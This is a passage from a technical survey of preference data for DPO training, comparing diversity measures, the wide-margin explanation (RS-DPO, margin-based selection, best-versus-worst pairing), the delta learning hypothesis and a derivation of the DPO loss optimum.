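Reading the Vendi score as a count of different answers can mislead, though. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sampled 15 answers per prompt on four creative benchmarks. Ordinary sampling from Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B gave average scores between 1.5 and 2.7. Scores could be this low even if all 15 answers differed, because answers to one prompt share a topic, which keeps their similarity high. For example, 15 answers with a similarity of 0.8 between each pair would score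 2.65.

The score also depends on the number of texts. With a pairwise similarity of one third, four responses score 3.46 and 15 score 10.0, although the mean distance is 0.667 in both cases. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, so they can't score above 4. Comparing candidate diversity between datasets therefore requires the same number of responses per prompt. For a whole dataset, the error in the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many texts.

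Few papers apply these measures to preference data. *Anyprefer* (2025) built a preference dataset for models that handle images and text, and measured its diversity by the condition number of the embeddings' covariance matrix, computed on 500 random examples. The condition number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and *Anyprefer* treats a smaller ratio as higher diversity. Its dataset had a smaller ratio than VLFeedback, the largest existing dataset of this kind. But the ratio measures how evenly the embeddings spread in different directions, not how far they spread, so a tight cluster of nearly identical texts could have a ratio of 1, the lowest possible.

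### Counting distinct answers

Semantic measures often group responses by meaning and count the groups. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this method on Llama-3-8B before and after alignment, with open-ended prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Ten samples from the base model fell into 8.13 groups on average, compared with 2.58 for the aligned model, but the base model's average reward was only 1.28, compared with 7.62 after alignment. Poor answers can therefore produce a high count, perhaps because incoherent responses rarely match one another in meaning.

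The number of groups doesn't reflect how many responses each group holds, but entropy does. If ten responses form groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1, the exponential of the entropy gives 2.6 effective groups. Groups of 3, 3, 2 and 2 give 3.9. Both sets have four groups, but a user of the model that produced the first set would see the same answer most of the time.

Deciding which answers match is easy when they are a few words long. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to name a shade of blue 100 times and got about 18 different shades. After being trained to give varied answers, the model named 40. Longer answers need a test of equivalence. A common test treats two answers as equivalent if a language model judges that each follows from the other, which is called mutual entailment.

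The entailment test works poorly for typical preference data because long answers rarely contain exactly the same information. In the vitamin D example, Falcon's two sentences couldn't entail UltraLM's three paragraphs, even if the paragraphs included everything in Falcon's answer. Almost every long response would form its own group, so the number of groups would be close to its maximum for any dataset. Grouping can also depend on the order of comparison. If A matches B and B matches C but A doesn't match C, B can end up grouped with A or with C, depending on which it is compared with first.

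Researchers who have access to the model can compute entropy from its token probabilities instead. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, define "canopy entropy" as the total uncertainty about a response's length and content. By the chain rule for entropy, it splits into two parts:

H(N, Y | X) = H(N | X) + H(Y | N, X)

Here X is the prompt, N the length and Y the text. The exponential of the total is the effective number of full responses the model might give. But it counts each wording separately, so ten paraphrases of one answer add as much to it as ten different answers with the same probabilities. After controlling for length, task and prompt, Cheng and colleagues found that entropy per token correlated nearly three times as strongly with semantic diversity in fine-tuned models as in base models. A base model and an aligned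 model with equal entropy therefore don't necessarily produce equally varied meanings.

### Labels, judges and readable features

Labels make prompt diversity easier to describe. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to label every prompt in several open DPO datasets with one of 12 task categories, a difficulty from "very easy" to "very hard", and a quality rating. Anyone can use such labels to compute the entropy of the task mix or the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two datasets. If prompts are spread evenly over the 12 categories, the effective number of categories is 12.

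Labels miss all variation within a category. A thousand rewordings of one coding question count the same as a thousand different coding questions. Labels also contain errors, even when people assign them. Su and colleagues used Wikipedia's topic categories as labels for sentences, and one of them checked 750 sentences by hand. About 18% gave no evidence of their assigned topic. One sentence about an engineer's university studies was labeled "Prisons" because the article was about the inventor of a metal detector that prisons use.

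A language model can also judge variety directly. For each prompt, *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) forms one pool of responses with rewards near the highest and another with rewards near the lowest. In one version, a language model then picks the most distinctive response from the high-reward pool as the chosen response and the least distinctive from the low-reward pool as the rejected one. A judge can notice a new plot or argument that an embedding would miss. But its picks only compare responses within a pool, so they can't show whether one dataset is more diverse than another. The judge's idea of "different" also may not match a reader's.

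Interpretable features can describe what separates chosen from rejected responses. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of the features respond to something a person can name. *SparseRM* (2025) looked for the features most closely tied to preferences on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Four of the top ten concerned the correctness of statements, including "negation or disagreement" and "WRONG, untrue remarks".

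*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) did something similar on RM-Bench, using GPT-4o to describe each feature. It then sorted the features by whether their activity rose or fell with human preference. Features for structured calculation and ethical considerations were among those that rose. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) used UltraFeedback to train a small add-on that steers the model through sparse features, which makes the effect of preference training easier to inspect.

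Features could reveal a kind of variety that the other measures miss. For example, if the chosen response is longer in 90% of a dataset's pairs and differs in no other consistent way, the model would learn the same thing from almost every pair, even if the prompts and responses were very diverse. The weak point is the feature descriptions, which a language model writes from examples and which may be too broad or wrong.

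### Do embedding measures track known diversity?

Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding measures on datasets of 10,000 items each, whose diversity they controlled. They changed one property at a time over five levels: the number of categories (variety), how evenly items were spread over them (balance) or how unrelated the categories were (disparity). They then checked whether each measure ranked the five datasets in the right order, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect.

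Six measures reached at least 0.9 on all three properties, with little variation between runs, on simulated vectors, but none did on sentences from Wikipedia. The correlation for mean pairwise distance fell to roughly half its simulated value, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. The correlation may have fallen partly because mean distance levels off as topics are added. If topics are unrelated, going from 10 to 50 of them raises the mean distance only from 0.90 to 0.98, and noise in real text can hide so small a change. The log-determinant dropped from 1.00 to 0.24 on disparity.

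Graph entropy, which measures how evenly each text's distances to all the others are distributed, had the highest average on Wikipedia text, at 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. It can rank datasets well, but its values give no useful idea of how large the differences are. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,000 lines of news text and then mixtures that also included scientific abstracts, code and video transcripts. The Vendi score rose from 90 to 203, while graph entropy rose only from 6,898 to 6,902, out of a maximum of 6,907 for 1,000 texts.

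These tests used single sentences of 100 to 300 characters. Preference responses are often many times longer, so the rankings of the measures may not hold for them.

### The choice of embedding model

The choice of embedding model can affect the result more than the choice of measure. Velayuthan's group compared about 800 human essays with a similar number written by language models on the same topics. With a semantic embedding, the Vendi scores were 89.0 for the human essays and 83.8 for the models' essays, and the mean distances were almost identical. With an embedding trained to capture writing style, the mean distance was 0.348 for the human essays and 0.089 for the models' essays. The models' essays covered about as many ideas but were much more alike in style. A paper that reports only "embedding diversity" could therefore find them about as varied as the human essays or much less varied,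 depending on the embedding.

Embeddings that all aim to capture meaning agree more closely, but not always. Shen and colleagues tried several sentence embeddings on preference data, and the similarities between responses were highly correlated across them. Su and colleagues found larger disagreements when they computed dataset-level measures. Mean pairwise distance tracked balance poorly with MiniLM, a small embedding model, but reasonably with Qwen3 and well with E5, which are both large. Graph entropy's correlation with disparity fell from 0.80 with MiniLM to 0.50 with Qwen3. Both findings can hold because embeddings can agree on which two responses are most alike and still disagree on how spread out a whole dataset is.

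### Length, and scores that models can exploit

Response length distorts both lexical and embedding measures. The type-token ratio, which divides the number of different words by the total, falls as a text gets longer because common words repeat. Embeddings compress any text into a fixed number of values, often by averaging over tokens, and Cheng and colleagues warn that this can dilute the variety in long responses. Preference training tends to make responses longer, so a fall in either measure after training may be partly due to length. Cutting texts to a fixed length before embedding them makes scores more comparable but leaves out everything after the cut.

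Training on a diversity score exposes further weaknesses in the score. *Forty Shades of Blue* rewards a response for its embedding distance from the nearest other response to the same prompt. It penalises excessive length, language switching and formatting errors, since each can raise that distance without making the response more useful. It also gives the diversity reward only to responses above a quality threshold. A dataset can score highly for the same reasons even if nobody optimised it for diversity. Two otherwise equal prompt collections will differ in measured diversity if one contains a few more languages.

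### Correlation with results after training

A measure can track diversity correctly and still fail to predict which data train a better model. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested whether diversity measures predict model performance, but they used instruction data, which contain one response per prompt and no preference pairs. They built 53 datasets of 10,000 samples each with different selection methods, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each, and combined the scores on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B on 25 datasets.

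They also proposed a new measure, NovelSum. For each sample, it adds up the distances to all the others, weighting the nearest by 1, the second nearest by 1/2, the third by 1/3 and so on. It enlarges distances in crowded regions such as maths and code, because a model can still learn different things from samples that look similar there. The table gives the correlation of several measures with performance after training, averaging the Pearson and Spearman coefficients.

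| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Log-determinant | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Sum of pairwise cosine distances | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Facility location (coverage of the source data) | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Vendi score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Cluster inertia (spread around cluster centres) | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The correlation for facility location nearly vanished with the second model. Each model supplied its own embeddings, so the change could come from the embeddings or from what the model learned.

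NovelSum's correlation of 0.97 is impressive but probably somewhat inflated. Yang and colleagues designed the measure after studying where other measures failed on these same datasets, and the result depends on its settings. Doubling the exponent on the density correction lowers the correlation to 0.76, and removing the weights for nearness lowers it to 0.55. Some of the datasets also consisted largely of duplicates, including one type with only 100 unique samples, and models trained on them performed far worse than models trained on data chosen by any selection method. These extreme cases raise the correlation of any measure that detects repetition.

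There is some evidence that NovelSum is also useful for selecting training data. A model trained on 10,000 samples chosen to maximise NovelSum scored 78.1% on AlpacaEval, compared with 75.5% for one trained on randomly selected samples.

Comparisons between existing datasets are weaker evidence because the datasets differ in more than diversity. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, built a dataset of 234,000 science questions that had the highest Vendi score of six datasets, at 385, though some of the others were several times larger. Models trained on it also performed best. Qwen3-8B averaged 60.8 on six science benchmarks, compared with 56.4 when trained on the strongest alternative. But the dataset also had the longest questions and fewer questions with missing context than the others, and over 93% of its questions required multi-step or research-level reasoning. Any of these differences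 could explain the gain.

A total diversity score over whole preference examples would also combine kinds of variety that should be measured separately. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) varied the diversity of instructions and of responses in separate experiments on instruction data. In preference data, the difference between chosen and rejected responses can also vary. In the closest test on preference data, Shen and colleagues selected pairs with dissimilar responses, but they tested only one measure and looked at reward-model accuracy rather than DPO.

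| Measure | What raises it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence | Outcomes that are more common in one set than the other | Which set is better, how alike the outcomes are, and variety within each set |
| Kernel distance | Two sets with different embeddings | Anything the embedding or kernel ignores, and variety within each set |
| Mean pairwise or centroid distance | Texts that are further apart on average | Duplicates, if other texts are far apart |
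| Log-determinant | Vectors that span a larger volume | Most other variation once there is a duplicate |
| Vendi score | More groups, more evenly filled and less alike | Quality, and differences the embedding ignores; only comparable at equal sample sizes |
| Clusters of equivalent answers | More distinct meanings | Quality, and degrees of difference; unreliable for long answers |
| Entropy of token probabilities | More possible wordings and lengths | Whether the wordings differ in meaning |
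| Task and topic labels | A wider or more even mix of categories | Variation within a category |
| Judgement by a language model | Whatever the judge considers distinctive | Differences between datasets, if the judge only ranks responses to one prompt |
| Interpretable features | More kinds of difference between chosen and rejected responses | Differences for which there is no readable feature |

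## The view that a large margin drives the gains

Supporters of the margin explanation argue that a label is more likely to be right when the gap in reward between the two responses is wide. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller picks the worse response 38% of the time if the true rewards differ by 0.5, but only 5% of the time if they differ by 3. A wrong label trains the model toward the worse response and cancels out a right one. Out of 100 pairs with the narrow gap, about 62 labels are right and 38 are wrong, a net of 24 right labels. With the wide gap the net is about 90, so if every label has an equally strong effect, one wide-gap pair contributes as much as nearly four narrow-gap pairs.

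A wide gap should also give training a clearer direction. Any two responses differ in phrasing, layout and other incidental ways, and a DPO step makes the chosen response's distinguishing features more likely, whether or not they made it better. Quality makes up more of the difference when one response is much better than when the two are almost equally good and differ mostly in incidental ways.

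### RS-DPO

Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, built an early method on this idea and tested it on Llama-2-7B. The name combines rejection sampling and DPO, and the method has six steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model on about 9,000 high-quality conversations.
2. Sample 16 responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model.
3. Score every response with an external reward model.
4. For each of the 120 possible pairs, compute σ((r(A) − r(B)) / τ), where A is the higher-scoring response and τ is a constant called the temperature.
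5. Keep every pair for which the result exceeds a threshold η, with A as the chosen response.
6. Train the fine-tuned model on these pairs with DPO.

With τ = 1, step 4 gives the Bradley-Terry probability that A is better, and a threshold of 0.85 requires an external margin of at least 1.73. On 10,300 prompts from HH-RLHF, 32,640 pairs passed, under 3% of all possible pairs. A prompt can supply many pairs or none.

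The table gives the main results on HH-RLHF. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10. The win rates come from 300 questions in the first version of AlpacaEval and have a standard error of about 2.5 points.

| Training data | Examples | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | – | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| Best of 16 only, with SFT | 10,300 | 4.84 | 60.2% |
| The dataset's original pairs | 10,300 | 5.26 | 65.3% |
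| Best and worst of 16 | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.90 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.85 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.80 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7% |

Fine-tuning on the best responses alone brought no improvement, while training on the same responses paired with the worst ones added 12 points on AlpacaEval. The rejected response seems to matter, although the training method changed too. The difference was much smaller on a second dataset, WebGPT, where fine-tuning on the best responses reached 68.2% and training on best-and-worst pairs reached 69.2%.

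RS-DPO's lead over best-and-worst pairs probably comes from having more pairs, so it is poor evidence for wide margins. When Khaki and colleagues cut the RS-DPO data to 10,300 pairs, it scored 5.37 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.34 for best-and-worst pairs. Their own results suggest that this difference, which they count as a win, is noise. In a test of the temperature, they used τ = 0.8 with η = 0.85, which requires the same external margin (1.39) as τ = 1 with η = 0.80. The two datasets were almost the same size (63,796 and 63,938 pairs), yet the trained models differed by 0.05 on MT-Bench and 2.3 points on AlpacaEval.

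Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 admits pairs with narrower margins, and it left scores the same or better with both reward models tested. Lowering it to 0.80 had mixed effects. With one reward model on WebGPT, it cut the AlpacaEval win rate from 74.9% to 67.6%.

The threshold changes other properties besides the margin. The widest gaps tend to involve the best of the 16 responses, so a high threshold raises the quality of the chosen responses. It also removes prompts whose 16 responses all score alike, which changes the prompt mix and candidate diversity.

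### Margins as protection against noise

RS-DPO relies on a single reward model, whose errors can create wide margins that aren't real. Deng and colleagues start from this problem. They model the reward as a weighted sum of the response's features, and the label as depending on the true margin plus a random error. They show that when the errors are small compared with the margin, the weights that best fit these labels are smaller than the true weights, an effect they call parameter shrinkage.

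Like randomly flipped labels, a labeller's errors in judging the margin shrink the estimated margin, even if those errors average out to zero. Suppose the true margin is 2 and the labeller's error is equally likely to be +2 or −2. The labeller then prefers the better response 98% or 50% of the time, which averages 74% instead of the 88% expected without errors. A reward model fitted to these labels would give a margin of only 1.05.

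Selecting pairs with large observed margins instead increases the fitted weights, because errors seldom reverse a large margin and a pair is more likely to be selected if its error widened the margin. Deng and colleagues argue that this parameter inflation can offset the shrinkage.

However, the argument gives no reason for the two effects to be equal. If the selected pairs are perfectly separable, larger weights always reduce the loss, so training needs regularisation or early stopping. Shrinking all margins by the same factor also leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, and lowering DPO's β by that factor would correct for the shrinkage. The better reason to select pairs with wide margins is that doing so removes wrong labels.

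Deng and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B on sets of 2,000 pairs selected by margin. They took external margins from Skywork, a strong reward model, and implicit margins from a small DPO-trained model. Their own method, Bayesian aggregation, keeps the pairs with the highest combined probability. A margin of −2 or below from either source counts as a probability of zero, which rules the pair out. The table gives win rates as judged by GPT-4.

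| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest external margins | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| External margins near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative external margins | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
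| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Bayesian aggregation | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Pairs with negative margins, whose labels contradict the reward scores, did by far the most damage. In five of the six comparisons, moving from negative to near-zero margins helped more than moving from near-zero to large margins. This supports the claim about wrong labels more than the claim about a clearer direction.

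Neither margin was reliable by itself. The pairs with the largest implicit margins did worse than random pairs on Reddit summaries, and those with the largest external margins did slightly worse than random pairs on HH-RLHF. The loss also fell just as quickly on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones, so a quick drop in loss doesn't show that the data are good.

In a larger test, Deng and colleagues used Bayesian aggregation to select 6,000 pairs, or 10% of the data, from each of two datasets: UltraFeedback and a version of it with responses sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained the base and instruct versions of Llama-3-8B on each selection. On AlpacaEval 2, models trained on the selected pairs beat those trained on the full dataset by 1.4 to 4.1 points in length-controlled win rate and by about 4 points in raw win rate. They also beat models trained on 6,000 random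 pairs by 5 to 10 points in length-controlled win rate, so shorter training can't explain the result.

Training on 10% of the data instead of all of it raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 18.0% to 26.0%, but raised Qwen-2.5-14B's only from 50.0% to 50.2%. On the original UltraFeedback, selecting by implicit margin alone came within 0.4 points of the combined method. Combining margins therefore helps mainly by avoiding the failures of each one on particular datasets.

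Deng and colleagues also tested selection during three rounds of iterative DPO, a form of online DPO. In each round, the model generated five responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and the standard method paired the best response with the worst. Keeping only 5,000 of these pairs per round raised the final length-controlled win rate from 44.5% to 48.5% for the instruct model and from 29.0% to 32.3% for the base model.

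They trained each model only once, so the smaller differences may be noise. They also didn't hold the quality of the chosen responses fixed, and a pair with a wide external margin usually has a high-scoring chosen response. They say that low-margin pairs in the iterative experiment usually came with poor prompts, so the filter may have worked partly by removing those prompts. Qi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about implicit margins, reporting good results from the 10% of pairs with the smallest ones.

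### When the rejected response is too bad

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, widened the margin by drawing more samples per prompt and pairing the best with the worst, and found that this helped only up to a point. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

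To find a better rule, they sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. For each prompt, they computed the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the scores and picked seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to 1 and 2 SD on either side of it. They built one dataset for each of the 21 possible pairs and trained four models on each dataset.

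The strongest result in favour of the margin explanation comes from comparing a wide pair with a narrow one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 48.18% when the response 2 SD above the mean was paired with the one 2 SD below, but only 34.63% when it was paired with the one 1 SD above. The chosen response was 2 SD above the mean in both cases, so its quality can't explain the difference of almost 14 points. The wide pair also beat the conventional pairing of the best and worst of five responses by about three points, and the pairing of the best and worst of all 200 by about five.

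Xiao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 400 samples. Down a column of the table, the chosen response stays fixed and the external margin narrows.

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: 2 SD above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 SD below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 SD below the mean | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 SD above the mean | 42.3% | 35.2% |
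| 2 SD above the mean | 28.4% | – |

When the chosen response is the highest-scoring one, win rates are nearly the same whether the rejected response is average or 2 SD below average. They drop sharply only if the rejected response is nearly as good as the chosen one or is the worst of the 400.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop at the extreme to the gap between the highest and lowest scores, which grows with the number of samples. They put this gap into the DPO loss, which flattens when the gap is large, and conclude that the model gets little signal and overfits to outliers. But this gap is the external margin, which doesn't appear in the DPO loss.

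Their results also suggest that the problem is the lowest response itself rather than too wide a gap. Pairing the lowest response with the one 2 SD above the mean, instead of with the highest, narrows the gap but does slightly worse. Replacing the lowest response with one 2 SD below the mean adds 7 to 11 points.

The worst of 400 responses is a rare failure, perhaps text that repeats itself or breaks off. A model can quickly learn to make such text less likely, and best-and-worst pairs had the lowest training loss of the six datasets that Xiao and colleagues tracked. Once the implicit margin is large, the pair has almost no weight in training. By then the model has learned to avoid something it did once in 400 attempts, but little about its more common faults. The lowest score is also the one most likely to be a mistake by the reward model.

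Extreme pairs aren't always harmful. Melikidze and colleagues got their 28.9-point gain by pairing the best and worst of 30 responses, and Xiao's group still saw a small improvement with 20 responses.

Xiao and colleagues recommend using the lowest-scoring of 5 random samples as the rejected response and the highest-scoring of all n samples as the chosen one. Win rates rose for all four models as n grew from 5 to 200, apart from a slight dip for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average only 1.2 SD below the mean, well within the flat part of the table. The rule raises both the quality of the chosen response and the external margin, so we can't tell from its success which one is responsible. Xiao and colleagues also didn't measure how different the texts were, and responses with very different scores may differ more in content and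 style.

### Learning from two weak responses

If the quality gap between two responses is what matters, a model should be able to learn from a pair that are both worse than what it can already write. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) make this claim in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, where "delta" means the quality gap. They first removed all responses by the strongest models from UltraFeedback. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same chosen responses, paired with worse ones, raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

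Next they tested a property they could count, the number of sections with bold headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averages 5.9 such sections when a prompt asks for them. They trained it on 16,384 examples with only two or three sections each.

| Training | Bold sections per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 sections | 2.9 |
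| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |

SFT pulled the model towards the number of sections in its examples. DPO trained it to add more sections, and it went far beyond the number in any example. The control runs rule out a general effect of DPO training. But every pair differed by only one section, the smallest possible gap, so this experiment shows that a consistent difference can have a strong effect, not that a wide one does. The pairs also all differed in nearly the same way. Because no pair showed a limit on the number of sections, the model ended up turning nearly every word into a heading.

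Real differences in quality have less consistent effects. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of the 3-billion-parameter version, its average score rose only from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. The chosen responses were the model's own, so the small gain can't come from copying better answers.

### Matching the Tülu 3 data

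The main experiment used the recipe for Tülu 3, a family of open models. Its developers collected responses from many models, including some with over 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected response from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better instead of using a judge. GPT-4o agreed on 80.5% of pairs.

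| Preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The 63.4 is the best result from five random seeds. Tülu 3's developers also picked the best of several runs, so the comparison is fair, but a lead of 0.4 is effectively a tie. The tie is still surprising, because GPT-4o rated the chosen responses at only 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for those in the Tülu 3 data. With OLMo-2-7B-SFT as the starting model, the 3B-over-1.5B pairs again matched the original data, at 55.0 against 54.8.

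The chosen responses were strong in some areas, though. Qwen 2.5 3B has about the same overall average as the starting model, but it scores 63.1 on MATH, a test of competition problems, where the starting model scores 31.2. Some of the improvement in maths could therefore come from the quality of the chosen responses. The results on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, are more convincing because Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores 66.2, almost 10 points below the starting model. Training the starting model to prefer the 1.5B model's answers to those of the 0.5B model still raised its score from 76.0 to 79.8.

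In the 3B-over-1.5B data, rejected responses were also longer than chosen ones, averaging 777 tokens against 709, and used a smaller vocabulary. Geng and colleagues suspect that the smaller models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. The model trained on this data may partly have learned to avoid such repetition. In the Tülu 3 data, chosen and rejected responses have almost the same length.

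A model can be better than another overall but less safe. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick into unsafe answers than the 1.5B model, scoring 57.6 on tests of resistance to such attacks, while the 1.5B model scores 71.1. Training on 3B-over-1.5B pairs lowered the starting model's score from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts that both datasets share may be partly responsible.

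### Twenty-one model pairs

Geng and colleagues then varied the size of the gap by pairing the seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 possible ways. They always used the larger model's response as the chosen one. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. Performance after training rose with the average gap in these scores until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. The Tülu 3 data, built very differently, fit the same curve.

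Pairing chosen responses from the 72B model with rejected responses from the 32B or 14B model made the starting model worse. These were the only two harmful combinations. The same 72B responses helped when the rejected responses came from smaller models, so high-quality chosen responses are not enough on their own.

During the two harmful runs, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that both responses were much better than what the starting model could write, so training suppressed good behaviour. Wrong labels may also have contributed, since the larger of two strong models may give the better answer only slightly more often than the smaller one.

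The quality of the chosen responses still made some difference. Pairs with chosen responses from the 1.5B model helped less than expected from their gap, probably because that model is much weaker than the starting model. Geng and colleagues also compared the best pairing for each chosen model. The gain grew with the chosen model's strength until that model was as strong as the starting model, and grew little after that.

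The 21 datasets can't fully separate the effect of a wider gap from the effect of better chosen responses, because the two always go together for any given rejected model. Each dataset also draws on just two models from one family, so the experiment provides little evidence about diversity.

### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a simple version of their claim for logistic regression. Each model is a vector θ that sorts inputs into two classes, and a vector θ* gives the true classes. Inputs are normally distributed, so a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and θ*. If α is the cosine of that angle, an accuracy of 80% corresponds to α = 0.81, 70% to 0.59 and 60% to 0.31.

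For each input, a teacher θ_c supplies the chosen label and a less accurate teacher θ_r the rejected one. If the teachers agree, the input has no effect. Averaged over all inputs, training moves the student in the direction

v = θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖

The part of v that points towards the truth is α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate, even if both are worse than the student. For teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60%, it is 0.28. The rest of v consists of the teachers' errors. The proof guarantees an improvement, given enough dimensions and a suitable amount of training, if

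(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ · e > 0

Here α₀ is the student's cosine, and e measures how much the errors in v overlap with the student's. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so e is usually close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and the two teachers above, 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of teacher pairs to help.

The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If all the errors in this example are perpendicular, the best stopping point raises the student's accuracy from 80% to only 80.2%. Training indefinitely would lower it to 57%, below both teachers, because the student would eventually follow v alone. The bold headings show a similar overshoot. The proof assumes that errors point in random directions, but language models trained on similar text probably share many errors. The proof also implies that a wider gap always helps more, which doesn't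 match the levelling-off at 0.55.

### Results with other models

Developers have since used the method on a larger scale. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B made the Olmo 3 model worse, but the same traces became useful for DPO once the developers paired them with even worse responses, which they deliberately made as poor as possible. These rejected responses were a weak model's ordinary answers, so they weren't outliers like the worst of 400 samples.

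Single model pairs have produced less impressive results elsewhere. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on several datasets and compared average scores on seven benchmarks. An existing preference dataset designed for OLMo 2 1B added 3.18 points. Pairing responses from OLMo 2 32B with those from the 1B model added 1.32, and pairing Qwen3 4B with Qwen3 0.6B added 0.15. Replacing the 4B model with a 32B one, which should widen the gap considerably, raised the gain only to 0.17.

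One possible reason is that when all chosen responses come from one model and all rejected ones from another, the model being trained can reduce its loss by learning to recognise each model's style. Mixing responses from several models would make this harder, but it would also increase candidate diversity and could change the quality of the chosen responses.

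## The view that better chosen responses drive the gains

Supporters of the chosen-quality explanation argue that DPO mostly teaches a model what the better responses look like, so improving a preference dataset means improving its chosen responses. On this view, any benefit from a wide margin between chosen and rejected responses comes mostly from the chosen responses being better. Pan and colleagues support this view with a theorem and controlled experiments.

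### The optimum of the DPO loss

The theorem concerns a single prompt and assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l. To find the model that minimises the DPO loss, take two possible responses, A and B. Pairs with A chosen and B rejected turn up at a rate of π_w(A) · π_l(B), and pairs with the roles reversed at a rate of π_w(B) · π_l(A). When A and B meet, the odds that A is the chosen one are therefore

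(π_w(A) / π_l(A)) / (π_w(B) / π_l(B))

The DPO loss is the standard loss for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and it reaches its minimum when the predicted odds match the actual ones. The model's predicted log-odds are r̂(A) − r̂(B), so the optimal implicit reward of any response y is log(π_w(y) / π_l(y)) plus a constant. Since r̂(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), solving for π gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β)

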